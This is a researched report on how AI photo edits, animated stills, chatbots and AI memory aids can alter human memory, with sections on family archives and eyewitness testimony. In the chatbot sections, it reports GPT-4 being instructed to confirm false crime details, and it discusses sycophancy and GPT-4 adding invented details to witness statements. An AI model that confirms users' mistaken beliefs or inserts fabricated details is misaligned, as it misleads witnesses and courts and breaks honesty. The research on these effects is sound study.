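Phone editing matches the study most closely when a person has seen both versions of a picture. Suppose a friend passes a phone around at a wedding to show the day's pictures, then posts them the next morning with a few changes. Guests who saw them on the phone have seen an original and then an edited version, as the participants did. Guests who see only the posted set remember the day but not an earlier picture, so their case is more like that of a merged group photo.

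The friend who made the changes knows about them, but the guests may not. Samsung's visible watermark might show them that AI altered a picture, but not which part. Among still pictures from phones, the experiment therefore applies best to those edited by someone other than the viewer.

Even so, a friend is more likely to smooth someone's skin or remove a litter bin than to add a military vehicle. The experiment did not examine how often friends make edits that change a picture's meaning, and that remains an open question.

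### Stills turned into videos

Google Photos can turn a photo into a short video clip, which may include sound. Google says the "subtle movements" option makes the people in the picture wave or smile, and that adults can type a description of the movement they want. In September 2025 Google upgraded the tool with its Veo 3 video model. By Samsung's description, its Live effect does less, adding a slow zoom, pan or swivel to a photo. Apple's June announcement lists no comparable tool.

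A still photo doesn't record what happened next, so a model that animates it generates movement that the photo never captured. The MIT team made its clips this way, mostly letting Luma's software set the motion, so Google's tool closely matches the experiment. The results suggest that it matters which picture someone animates, since only the videos of edited pictures clearly raised errors.

However, the questions were about details that a still picture can show, not about movement, such as whether the bride had waved. If a grandson animates a portrait of his late grandmother so that she waves at the camera, he might one day remember a gesture she never made, even if the portrait itself was accurate. The experiment provides no direct evidence about how likely that is.

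Google Photos files each clip under the day the owner made it, not the day of the original photo. While the clip stays in that library, the date gives the owner a clue that it is not a recording of the event, but someone who receives the clip in a message doesn't have that clue.

### A bystander removed from a photo

Suppose a phone owner photographs a friend on a café terrace, with a man in a red jacket at the next table. The phone replaces the man with an empty chair. A month later, the owner looks at the photo, and somebody asks who else was there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues illustrate their paper with a similar case, in which the owner gives false testimony about a possible crime scene. Several steps lead from the edit to the wrong answer, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

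In the researchers' illustration, an automatic filter erases the bystanders without keeping the original, and the caption describes this as an existing feature of Google Photos and other camera apps. But according to Google's and Samsung's published instructions and Engadget's guide to Clean Up, the owner starts the removal in all three tools, even if the software suggests what to remove. A phone that erases a stranger unasked is therefore hypothetical, though an owner could realistically tap a suggestion without paying much attention to it.

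The owner must also have noticed the man, or there is no memory of him for the photo to change. An owner who hadn't noticed him might still answer "nobody", but so might someone who had never edited the picture and no longer had it. The unedited photo would have corrected them both. The edit has removed that correction, but it hasn't made the owner's memory worse.

The researchers' untested hypothesis is that if the owner did notice the man, the photo will mislead them only when they have forgotten the edit, or when they remember tidying the picture but not what was in it.

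Some of the MIT edits were removals, so there is better evidence that a picture with a missing detail can lead to wrong answers. But none of the nine edits listed in the paper removed a whole person, and the published averages combine removals with additions. Removals might have a weaker effect than the combined average suggests, because a viewer can remember seeing an added vehicle but not an absent man.

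The effect of a month's delay is also conjecture, since the participants answered within minutes. Over a month, the owner's memory of the terrace would weaken, and probably the memory of the edit too, while the photo would stay the same. This is a good reason to expect more errors.

Finally, the questions in the experiment were about a picture, whereas "Who was there?" requires the owner to recall a place. Most people know that a photo shows only part of a place, so a careful owner might reply that the terrace was busy and that the picture doesn't prove anything. The empty chair makes that reply harder, because the edited photo shows the next table with nobody at it, whereas cropping the man out would have removed the table too.

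A wrong answer is quite possible, but only the influence of the altered picture has experimental support. The experiments used other kinds of edits, and the participants had not made the edits themselves and were tested within minutes of seeing them.

### Older alterations and harmless edits

People changed photographs long before phones could do it for them. A photographer who tells a wedding party to smile alters every face in the picture, and one who waits for a stranger to walk past keeps the stranger out of it without any software. Retouchers could paint people out of prints by hand. Some of these methods affect memory differently from an AI edit. Posing changes the event itself, so a guest who remembers the bride smiling for the camera is right, even if she had been crying a minute earlier. Retouching changes only the picture, so painting someone out of a chair by hand makes the photograph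 as false as removing them with AI.

Many phone edits also change nothing that anyone will need to remember. Samsung's suggested edits include erasing reflections and shadows, and cleaning up moiré, the striped pattern that sometimes appears in digital photos. The MIT researchers asked about exactly the details they had altered, so their results show how often people are wrong when asked about an altered detail, not how often an edited photo causes a mistake. Nobody ever asks about most litter bins. But owners decide what is unimportant when they edit the picture, and the man in the red jacket may have seemed as unimportant as a litter bin.

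An edit can make a photo more accurate about who was present. Google's Add Me combines two pictures of the same scene. According to Google, one person takes the first picture, then hands over the phone and joins the group, and a second person lines up the frame and takes another. The group never stood in quite that arrangement, but everyone in the picture was there, including the photographer, whom an ordinary photo would have left out.

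## Personal photo archives

A family photo records what was in front of the camera and reminds people of the day it was taken. Suppose a family edits a beach picture to remove the walking frame next to the grandmother's chair. The picture is now a wrong record of her health that summer. It can still remind them of the wind and the argument about ice cream, and those who were there may remember the walking frame for years. But if they come to remember the day without the frame, the edit has changed what the family knows about her as well as what the picture shows.

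People who edit their own photos seem to care more about capturing a memory as they felt it than about factual accuracy. Researchers found this priority among the 12 people they interviewed for *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), who had edited personal photos with a generative AI tool. The participants readily changed the surroundings but found edits that touched on a person's identity unacceptable. That is reasonable for a keepsake, but it is a poor guide to which edits are safe for memory, because videos with edited surroundings raised errors almost as much as videos with edited people in the MIT experiment.

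The 12 participants also found that editing a picture was a way of remembering, which fits the suggestion that people who make an edit themselves have some protection against being misled by it. But interviews can't show whether the participants later misremembered anything. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI edits to people's own photos change what they remember. The closest evidence comes from experiments psychologists ran with childhood photos about twenty years ago.

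### Doctored and genuine childhood photos

In 2002 Kimberley Wade and three colleagues tested whether a fake photo could make adults remember a childhood event that never happened. Relatives of 20 students supplied old family pictures, and the researchers pasted each student, as a child, into the basket of a hot-air balloon. The relatives confirmed that no such ride had happened. Over three interviews, each student looked at the fake and three genuine photos and tried to recall all four events. If a student remembered nothing, the interviewer asked them to imagine being back in the scene, a technique called guided imagery. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reports that seven students had a partial or clear false memory after the first interview and ten had one after the third.

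This is where the often-repeated figure of one half comes from, but only four of the ten memories were clear. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) report that students with clear false memories were 67% confident on average that the ride had happened. Those with partial memories were 25% confident, which means they thought it probably hadn't. Across all the experiments of this type that the paper reviewed, 47% of participants had some recollective experience of the invented event, but only 15% were likely to have what Brewin and Andrews would call a full memory. A more recent Norwegian study, which Drouin and colleagues also describe, used a voyage on a Viking ship as the invented event. Eight of the 20 students came to remember it, six of them clearly.

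In *Time to rewrite your autobiography?*, Wade and Laney (2008) conclude that a doctored photo is enough to produce false memories without any verbal description. That conclusion leaves out the interviewer's role. In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues note that nobody in a later balloon experiment reported anything false until the guided imagery began. Few families do imagery exercises over an album, but a parent who keeps insisting "you must remember, you loved it" is doing something similar.

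A photo can also mislead without any editing. Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004), in *True Photographs and False Memories*, asked 45 undergraduates to recall three events from primary school, two supplied by their parents and one invented by the researchers. In the invented event, the student, aged six or seven, hid Slime (a brightly coloured toy gel) in the teacher's desk and had to sit facing a wall for half an hour. The story included the real teacher's name. The researchers randomly assigned 23 of the students to also receive their genuine class photo from each year. All the students spent a week trying to remember the prank, with guided imagery in the interviews and on the phone.

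At the end of the week, judges who didn't know which students had received photos read the students' accounts. They found false memories in 15 of the 23 students with a class photo and in 5 of the 22 without one. If the photo made no difference, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in 50 such experiments. Students with false memories reported reliving the false event about as strongly as real events from later school years, and being about as confident that it had happened. When students were told afterwards that one of the three events was made up, all but three picked the right one, perhaps because the experiment had concentrated on it. Some were still astonished, including one who said, "No way! I remember it!"

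The class photo showed no Slime and no prank, but Lindsay and colleagues suggest that it may have encouraged false memories in three ways. It made the story seem better supported, it gave students material for speculation, such as which classmate would have been their accomplice, and it supplied real faces that they could mix with what they imagined. The same can happen with an ordinary family album. If an uncle tells the wrong story about a birthday while pointing at an unedited photo of it, the family can come to misremember the event.

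Words may mislead more than doctored pictures do. In 2005 Maryanne Garry and Wade showed 44 young adults either a fake photo of a balloon ride or a short written description of it. In Brewin and Andrews's table, 82% of those who read the description reported some false recollection, compared with 50% of those who saw the photo. On a stricter count, which leaves out mental images that people did not take for memories, the figures were 41% and 29%. Garry and Wade attributed the difference to text leaving more to the imagination. Readers can fill in the scene with details from their own lives, such as their father's coat or their home town, whereas the photo settles what the balloon looked like.

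The later balloon experiment complicates this result. Wade and colleagues gave 53 people both the description and the photo, a few days apart, and varied the order. By the last interview, about 67% of those who had read the description first reported false images or memories, compared with about 41% of those who had seen the photo first. But at the first interview, when each person had been given only one of the two, the descriptions did not have the advantage over photos that they had in 2005. The researchers point out that the 2005 descriptions named the participant's home town and the newer ones did not. Whether words or pictures are stronger therefore probably depends on their content. Deepfake videos are also not consistently better than plain text at creating false memories, according to researchers cited in *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post feature by the Chinese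 technology site IT之家.

### Editing a day that really happened

Most AI edits to family photos change a detail of a real event rather than invent one. The figures from the balloon study are therefore hard to apply to these edits, and it isn't obvious whether they are too high or too low.

Drouin and colleagues describe an older account of how people acquire a false memory of a whole event. The person has to accept that the event is plausible, form an image or story of it, and then mistake that image or story for a personal recollection. A balloon ride that nobody in the family has ever mentioned can fail at the first step. An edited photo of a real holiday passes that step because the holiday took place, and it also supplies most of the image or story. Only the final source-monitoring error is still needed, so an edited holiday photo could mislead people more easily than a fake balloon ride,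 and without an interviewer.

Repeated viewing may add to this. Wade and Laney cite research in which people who imagined an action more often were more likely to claim, wrongly, that they had performed it. False reports of the balloon ride and the Slime prank also became more common from one interview to the next. But people in both experiments were trying hard to remember, unlike someone who glances at a framed picture at home.

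The review *Controlling unwanted memories* describes a study of museum visitors that comes closer to everyday viewing. Researchers first revived people's memories of a visit with photos those people had taken there, then showed them photos from a different tour. The review presents the results as support for the idea that reviving a memory opens it to new information. If that is right, an edited picture may be most dangerous in the middle of an album of accurate ones, because they bring the day back to mind just before the wrong detail appears.

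People may also remember less about what they photograph. *The cost of saving* reports an experiment in which people looked at artworks and photographed some of them. They later answered 78% of questions correctly about the works they had only looked at, but 63% about those they had photographed with their own phones. The score was similar, at 65%, for works photographed with a camera the experimenter provided. A parent who films a whole school play may therefore rely on the recording more than a grandparent who only watches, and have less memory to check it against if someone later edits it.

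On the other hand, someone who was present has other memories of the day that may contradict the picture, though it is uncertain how much protection these give. Wade and colleagues had considered that people who imagined a balloon and then saw a different one in the photo might notice the clash and grow suspicious. But the people who read the description first, and so had the most opportunity to notice it, ended up with more false images and memories.

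Recent personal experience doesn't guarantee protection either. In two experiments that Wade and Laney describe, people took a quiz, collecting play money from a bank for right answers and returning it for wrong ones. Two hours later, the researchers accused them of taking money they should have returned. Some saw a doctored video in which a red cross replaced the green tick on the screen. Almost all of those people confessed, and over 70% told someone they took for another participant that they had made the mistake. However, one wrong move in a long quiz is easy to miss, while few people would be similarly unsure whether their father came to their wedding. Participants could also have accepted that they made the mistake without remembering it.

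Other people's memories can help too. Wade and Laney report a study in which pairs of adult siblings tried to recall childhood events, including an invented balloon ride. Almost a quarter of the participants reported false memories, but the rate fell sharply after the siblings discussed the events with each other. However, each sibling also picked up details from the other, including false ones. Wade and Laney suggest that the rate fell because doubters made their siblings think harder about where a memory came from. This seems the most useful finding for families, who mostly look at old pictures together, though discussion helps only if somebody doubts the picture.

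An edit will also affect members of the same family differently. The parents in a beach picture may remember the walking frame clearly. Their son was two and has no memory of the day for the picture to distort, so he will believe what it shows. In thirty years, he may be the only one left to describe the day.

### Animated pictures of the dead

After their parents die, people have to rely more on photos to answer questions about the past. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a trend on TikTok and other platforms in which people use AI to animate photos of dead relatives and simulate interactions with them. The researchers worry that these clips could make it harder to tell real memories from fabricated ones and affect how people remember those relatives.

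The software has to invent the dead person's mannerisms, and viewers may come to remember these as real, even though they are unlikely to think the person waved at them last week. A daughter who watches her mother turn her head in a clip every evening may later recall the movement as her mother's own. Wade and Laney explain that people judge whether a memory is real partly by how much sensory detail it has, such as colour and sound. An animated portrait supplies that kind of detail, while the daughter's own memories of her mother may be fading.

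The MIT experiment did not test memory for movement, so it can't show how likely this is. The daughter has decades of other memories of her mother, which may limit the clip's influence on how she remembers her. A great-grandchild who never met the woman has no memories of her, so the clip can only create a belief about her. That belief could still spread, for example if the family starts to say that the child waves like her.

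When a mourner uses AI to animate a photo of a dead relative, comfort may matter more than accuracy, and it would be odd to hold a private keepsake to the standards of an archive. Problems arise when the clip replaces the photo in a shared album, or when one sibling finds it consoling and another finds it grotesque, and the relative, who has the best claim to object, cannot do so.

### AI memory aids

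Some people who warn about altered pictures also build devices that would make people depend more on recordings. According to IT之家, Pattie Maes became interested in memory aids partly because her mother had begun to forget who had visited the day before and what they had said, and wrote herself reminders, such as that her daughter would come in two weeks. Maes's group has since built several generations of external memory systems. Two of them, Memoro and MemPal, use AI and a device that the owner wears or carries to capture parts of daily life, so that the owner can later ask what somebody said or where the keys are.

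Early tests with older adults were promising, and similar products are already on sale, including smart glasses that help people with routines such as brushing their teeth. Maes's mother, now 96, has declined too far to benefit, but Maes is very optimistic that such systems will let many people live independently for longer.

A family photo with a wrong detail can still be a good reminder of a happy day, but a memory aid that gives the wrong place for the keys has failed, and its owner wastes an hour. Other mistakes could be more serious. *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training with Older Adults* gives the example of a person who thinks they took their medication today when they took it yesterday. An accurate recording would correct that mistake, but a faulty answer from an AI system could cause it.

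These systems interpret and summarise recordings as well as storing them, and they sometimes make mistakes. Someone with a good memory might notice that the summary of a phone call gives the wrong day for a visit. The people who need the device most are the least able to notice, because they have forgotten the call. At first they would have only a false belief about it, but hearing the same wrong answer several times could also give them a false memory. If the device lets the owner replay the original recording, the owner or a relative can check the summary against it, provided that one of them thinks to do so.

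### Altering pictures on purpose

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also argue that altered memories could do good. They propose that therapists treating post-traumatic stress disorder, phobias or other anxiety disorders could use AI to remove or blur the distressing parts of a picture connected with the trauma. The patient might work through a series of versions, each slightly less distressing than the last, and form calmer associations with the event. They compare this to exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear. They say only qualified professionals should supervise it, and that the aim would be to help people heal, not to erase or completely falsify their memories.

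Their other proposal is about self-esteem. AI could edit a picture of someone giving a speech to improve their posture or make their gestures look more confident. Remembering the improved version might make their next speech easier. AI could also produce pictures of successes that haven't happened yet, much as athletes picture a race before they run it.

Some evidence suggests that changing what people believe about their past can change their behaviour. Wade and Laney describe experiments in which researchers falsely told people that they had once been sick as children after eating hard-boiled eggs. Those who came to believe it often said that they liked eggs less and wanted to eat fewer of them. However, Brewin and Andrews found that false feedback of this kind reliably raised people's belief in an event but usually left them thinking that it probably hadn't happened. Losing a taste for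 eggs is also very different from recovering from an assault. The MIT experiment does not directly support either proposal, because the researchers did not measure distress or self-esteem.

Unaltered pictures may have some of the same benefits. The review *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* describes a study in which people watched a film clip that put them in a bad mood, then recalled happy memories with the help of pictures. Stock images, pictures of places and personal photos all improved their mood, and personal photos reduced negative feelings the most. Lifting a mood in the laboratory is far easier than treating trauma, but studies meant to show that falsified pictures help patients should first compare them with unaltered ones.

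Pataranutaporn and colleagues want full disclosure when AI edits are used to raise self-esteem, but disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem of consent. A speaker who remembers that software straightened her back has a flattering picture, which may well encourage her, without having a false memory. She acquires the false memory only once she has forgotten the edit, and by then she can't reconsider her consent because she doesn't know there is anything to reconsider. The therapist's patient faces the same problem with more at stake, particularly if the patient may one day have to give evidence about what happened.

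The objection from truthfulness is much stronger when an altered picture changes what a patient thinks happened than when it changes only how the memory feels. A patient who looks at a blurred picture of a car crash and still knows that the other driver died has not lost any true beliefs. The proposals include both kinds of treatment, and making a gloomy day look sunny is one that changes what the patient thinks happened, even if the stakes are small.

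False memories from therapy have harmed people other than the patient before. *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories* recounts how, in the 1990s, several patients recovered memories of abuse after intense therapy, and some accused relatives, occasionally in court. Memory researchers argued that suggestive techniques could have created such memories. Those therapists were looking for hidden suffering, whereas the MIT proposals would soften painful memories the patient already has. But a softened memory can also affect relatives. A patient who comes to remember a violent father as merely strict may tell a younger sister that she is exaggerating.

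The sister may be in the same photos. She loses nothing if the patient alters a private copy for therapy and leaves the original in the family album. But if the patient replaces the shared photo, they change the record of her past as well as their own, and she may have been relying on that photo to show that she remembered correctly.

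## Eyewitness testimony

Testimony is a witness's report, from memory, of something they saw or heard. A witness whose memory has changed since the event can give false testimony without lying. Such errors are harder to expose than lies.

A liar knows what happened and has to keep a different story consistent. In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer exploits that difficulty by looking for a motive, asking about things the liar may not have prepared, and comparing the answers with earlier ones. The threat of a perjury charge deters only people who know they are lying. An honest witness with a contaminated memory has no motive to lie and is not hiding anything. This witness can usually give more detail when pressed, because most of the memory is accurate and the false part may be just as vivid. If several witnesses have seen the same altered picture, they may all give the same wrong detail,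 and a jury could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### From the event to the courtroom

Suppose a woman sees two men fighting outside a bar, one of them with something dark in his hand. That evening she sees a picture of the fight online. Someone has used AI to sharpen a blurred frame from a bystander's video, and the dark object now looks like a pistol. She mentions the pistol while discussing the fight with a chatbot, which replies without questioning that detail. Ten days later she tells a detective that the man had a pistol. She signs a statement, rereads it before the trial a year later, and tells the jury the same thing.

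After the interview, the error becomes much harder to find because an official document now records the pistol as part of her account. Her early statement and later testimony match because she gave both after seeing the picture, but lawyers often treat such a match as a sign of reliability.

No experiment seems to have followed people along this whole route. *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings* (2026), a review of legal cases and psychological research, reports that no research has directly examined generative AI's potential to distort memory and elicit false confessions. That claim is too broad if it covers memory distortion on its own, since the MIT group had already published two experiments on that. But those experiments and the older research each cover only part of the route.

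### A doctored video and a false accusation

In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, Wade, Green and Nash (2010) tested whether fake footage could lead people to falsely accuse someone. The University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* describes the procedure. Each of 60 people sat next to a member of the research team, whom they took for another participant. Both gambled play money on a quiz much like the one in which doctored video led people to confess to taking money from the bank. The researchers filmed the session and doctored the footage so that this time the neighbour appeared to cheat.

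A third of the participants heard only that the researchers suspected their neighbour of cheating. Another third heard that a camera had recorded it, and the rest watched the fake video. The researchers then asked everyone to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating, but only if they really had. The participants knew their signatures could contribute to disciplinary action against the neighbour.

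Nearly 40% of those who watched the video signed, and another 10% signed when the researchers asked again. About 10% of those who had only heard about a video signed, as did about 5% of those who had heard nothing about one. Wade and colleagues say people who saw the video were three times more likely to sign than the others. The university's percentages imply a larger ratio, perhaps because the two sources count the second request differently. The groups were small, so nearly 40% means only seven or eight of 20 people.

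A signature also doesn't prove that a memory changed, because some participants may have just trusted the camera. Still, these participants had been in the room, unlike the people in the MIT picture study, and some signed anyway, though they'd had little reason to watch their neighbour.

### Misleading questions from a chatbot

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the interview stage in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, the chatbot study that some reporters confused with the picture experiment. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a store. After a game of Pac-Man, the control group was not interviewed. A second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question referred to a security camera in front of the store where the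 robbers "dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that the researchers introduced as a police AI. The fourth got them from a chatbot that used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to comment on each answer.

The researchers deliberately made these comments misleading by instructing GPT-4 to describe an answer as consistent with the evidence if it matched either the truth or the false detail. When a participant agreed that there had been a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match its records and that a tattoo might have been easy to miss. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but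 the participant later reported seeing one.

Everyone then took a memory test on the video, and almost everyone took it again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group accepted.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey with misleading questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
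| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, the GPT-4 group had 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group. False memories made up 36.4% of the group's answers about the five false details, or 1.8 per person, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the percentage as a share of users. They also used a low threshold, counting any answer of 5 or higher as a false memory on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes).

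After a week, the control group's number of false memories had nearly doubled while the GPT-4 group's had barely changed, so the ratio fell to 1.8. Nobody had interviewed the control group, but the first memory test had asked whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, and that question may have become a source of error a week later. The chatbot still had an effect after a week, but the "three times" figure applies only to the first day.

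In the survey group, misleading questions alone doubled the errors, in line with Loftus's research since the 1970s. Asking them through a scripted chatbot made no significant difference, but GPT-4's comments raised the errors significantly above those of both the survey and the scripted chatbot. The most harmful factor was therefore an interviewer who confirmed wrong answers. The study had no human interviewer who did the same, but Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback also increased false memories in witness interviews, so a police officer who confirms wrong answers might do as much harm.

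An ordinary chatbot could confirm a witness's mistakes without being told to mislead anyone. Chan and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to give answers that fit a user's beliefs rather than the truth. Since they told GPT-4 to mislead people, their results can't show how often a chatbot would confirm mistakes in an ordinary conversation about a crime.

### Writing a statement with GPT

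Witnesses might also use a chatbot to write their statements. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (CHI 2026), Zhou, Gong and colleagues had 28 people try this. Participants watched a 36-second security video of a suspected robbery once, and fifteen minutes later they wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. In the video, a person in a helmet enters a convenience store, people collapse and a yellow liquid spills, but no weapon is clearly visible.

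Thirteen people used GPT-4 as it normally works. The other 15 used a guided version, which followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. It asked open questions about things the person had already mentioned. If someone mentioned a vehicle, for example, the guided version would ask what colour it was, but not whether it was red.

An hour after writing, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video. The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 24.23 with the ordinary version and 24.20 with the guided one. Tossing a coin for each answer would average 25, though participants could also answer "unsure". Everyone used GPT to write their statement, so the study can't show whether using it improved or damaged their memory.

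The guided version may have had a different benefit. Its users who felt they understood the incident more clearly also tended to get more facts right (a correlation of 0.55). Zhou and colleagues did not find this link among users of the ordinary version, where people who felt they understood the incident clearly were more inclined to trust GPT's output (0.66). A witness's feeling of clarity helps a court only if it goes with accuracy, so this difference would matter if it held up in a larger study. With groups of 13 and 15 people, such correlations can easily appear or disappear by chance.

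Users of the ordinary version also judged the intruder more harshly. But that was the only significant difference among four kinds of judgment about the incident, and its p-value of 0.043 was just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The interviews are more revealing than the scores. Participants noticed when the ordinary version added sounds to their account of a silent video. They were less sure about plausible inventions, such as the colour of someone's clothes, and usually blamed their own memory. One participant, who suspected that GPT had added details, said, "I just didn't know how to correct it." Another user of the ordinary version was asked whether an accomplice had acted as a lookout, which could easily lead someone who hadn't seen an accomplice to remember one.

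Some participants submitted text written entirely by GPT. A detective reading such a statement could not tell which details came from the witness. The same problem arises when police officers use AI to draft their own reports.

### An AI-sharpened picture of the Alex Pretti shooting

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, on a street in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, and somebody used AI to sharpen one frame. The edited image, in which one of the agents had no head, spread across Instagram, Facebook, X and Threads, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026). Senator Dick Durbin displayed it during a speech in the US Senate, and his office later said staff had not realised it was edited.

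The original video was blurry at that moment, as Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* points out, so the software had to invent much of the detail. In the sharpened picture, Pretti appeared to have a handgun in his right hand, but Briceño (2026) established in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* that he was holding a phone. She also found an invisible watermark showing that someone had made or edited the picture with Google's AI.

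The Department of Homeland Security said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and that they had shot him in self-defence. *Videos and witness statements shed new light*, by Devine, Bordeaux and colleagues at CNN, analysed nine bystander videos. Pretti did have a gun with him, but the videos do not show him holding it. They show an officer taking it from his waistband seconds before the shooting. A witness who remembered a gun in Pretti's hand would therefore support the official account, while one who remembered a phone would contradict it.

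A children's face painter who stood about five feet from Alex Pretti made a declaration that reached the federal court on the day he was shot. Working Immigrants' *Witness statement on killing of Alex Pretti* reproduces it. Wynnie Savageford, whom agents had arrested shortly before the shooting, did not give federal investigators her account until 9 September, more than seven months later, according to MPR News' *Federal investigators interview key witness to Alex Pretti shooting, attorneys say* (2026). One of her lawyers said that the investigators might interview other witnesses too. Associated Press' *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (2026) reported that Minnesota's own investigation was still under way in late October.

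So the altered picture circulated for months while investigators could still question witnesses. None of these reports suggests that it changed anyone's account. Savageford had already said publicly in March that she recalled Pretti yelling at the agents to leave her alone. In one of the videos CNN analysed, he appears to shout this as agents lead an observer away.

This case is also easier to check than most because there are so many recordings. If a witness reported a gun in Pretti's hand, investigators could compare the claim with footage from several angles. They would have much less to check it against if the sharpened frame came from the only video and nobody had kept the original.

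### Rising confidence and the Steve Titus case

Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses, so a rise in confidence between the event and the trial can be as harmful as a wrong detail. Pataranutaporn and colleagues illustrate this with the case of Steve Titus, whom a jury in Washington State convicted of a rape committed in 1980. The victim had little confidence when she first picked Titus from a set of photographs. According to Loftus, the victim said only that his photo was the closest. The police then used suggestive identification procedures and gave her more information, and by the trial she was certain. Months later, new evidence pointed to another man, and she realised her mistake. Titus went free, but the conviction had ruined him financially and emotionally. He died at 35, just before his lawsuit against the police was due in court.

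Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer only once, after the second set of pictures, so they could not have observed anyone's confidence rise. The study therefore doesn't show how false stories on social media could inflate the confidence of a witness who started with little, although they claim it does.

In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), John Wixted and Gary Wells argued that an eyewitness's confidence is highly informative about accuracy when police first test the witness's memory, provided that they do it properly. Many psychologists had long believed that confidence was a poor guide. In a proper test, the line-up should contain only one suspect, who must not stand out. The officer in charge should not know which person is the suspect, should warn the witness that the culprit may be absent,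 and should record the witness's confidence immediately. Under these conditions, they concluded, very confident witnesses are usually right, and unsure witnesses are wrong much more often.

They did not extend this claim to confidence at trial, which police feedback and repeated questioning may have raised. They cited the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who had studied the trial records of 161 people convicted with the help of mistaken eyewitnesses and later cleared by DNA tests. In 57% of these trials, witnesses said they had not been certain when they first identified the defendant. On this view, the victim's early doubt in the Titus case was good evidence, and the police ruined it by questioning her until her doubt disappeared.

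Loftus accepts part of this argument. In 2021 she joined Wixted, Wells and Garrett in recommending that police test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, because each test can contaminate the next. But a year later, in *Convicting with confidence?*, she, Garrett and two other colleagues argued that some researchers were exaggerating the value of witnesses' initial confidence in real cases, and that the DNA exonerations provide less evidence about that confidence than those researchers had suggested.

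Altered pictures make this disagreement more important because witnesses can see them before they speak to the police. If a witness sees a sharpened frame online within hours and is first interviewed ten days later, that interview no longer tests an uncontaminated memory. A detective could then follow every recommendation and still record an account that is confident but mistaken.

The MIT picture experiment offers some support for this concern. Its combined score for accuracy and confidence allows a rough estimate of how confident people were in their right answers. The control group's score of 32.06 equals 7.94 right answers multiplied by the unknown confidence in them, minus 2.27 wrong answers multiplied by a confidence of 4.54. The control group's confidence in its right answers was therefore about 5.3. The same calculation gives about 5.4 for the group that saw videos of edited pictures.

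In the control group, people were more confident when they were right (5.3) than when they were wrong (4.5). In the group that saw videos of edited pictures, confidence was 5.4 whether people were right or wrong, so it did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Wixted and Wells would expect this pattern, but the estimate is crude because it treats everyone in a group as average. The control group's 4.5 may also be too low if the researchers entered a zero for people who made no mistakes.

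In the chatbot study, Chan and colleagues report that average confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the GPT-4 group as in the control group, at 1.02 and 0.475 on a scale up to 3. But they apparently counted people without false memories as zero. Their scoring rule gave any false memory at least 1 point, so the average could not otherwise have been as low as 0.475. Much of the doubling may therefore mean only that more people in the GPT-4 group had a false memory.

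In the GPT-4 group, confidence in true memories averaged 2.26. Confidence in false memories would probably average less than that even without the zeros, so even these participants seem to have been surer of what they had really seen. But the true memories may have been about easier details, and neither MIT study asked anyone to identify a person, which is what Wixted and Wells wrote about.

### Protecting a witness's memory

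The best protection is to record the witness's account before anything can contaminate it. When there are too many witnesses to interview at once, police can hand out the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet developed by the psychologists Fiona Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher in which witnesses write down what they remember. However, in experiments published in 2009, Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that recalling an event immediately could make people more susceptible to misinformation afterwards. Even if a witness's memory later changes, a lawyer can compare the later testimony with the first account.

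Interviewers can also ask what the witness has seen online, whom they have talked to, and whether they have discussed the event with a chatbot. It is better to ask after the witness has described the event freely, since the questions could bring an altered picture back to mind. The answers will be incomplete because people forget most of what they scroll past, and someone who has mistaken a detail from a picture for a detail of the event will not think to mention the picture.

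Even a partial answer can be useful, though, because an altered picture often contains something that was never at the scene. If the woman outside the bar describes a pistol with a silver grip, and the grip is silver only in the sharpened picture, investigators have strong reason to suspect that the picture contaminated her memory. To check this, they need copies of the pictures that were circulating before her interview. A chatbot conversation is easier to check if she has kept it, because the transcript shows whether she or the chatbot mentioned the pistol first.

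In England and Wales, Practice Direction 57AC already requires some of this disclosure. It applies to trial witness statements signed since April 2021 in the Business and Property Courts, which mainly hear commercial disputes. The statement must list the documents the witness looked at or was shown for the purpose of preparing it. On important disputed facts, witnesses should also say how well they remember and whether documents have refreshed their memory. Its guidance describes memory as "fluid and changeable" and warns that people may not notice when theirs has altered.

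English civil courts count photographs as documents, so a witness would have to list an edited picture that a solicitor showed them while preparing their statement, but not one they had seen on Instagram six months earlier. This requirement doesn't apply to criminal trials. A criminal version aimed at altered pictures would need to cover everything the witness remembered seeing about the event since it happened, which would make the list longer and much less reliable.

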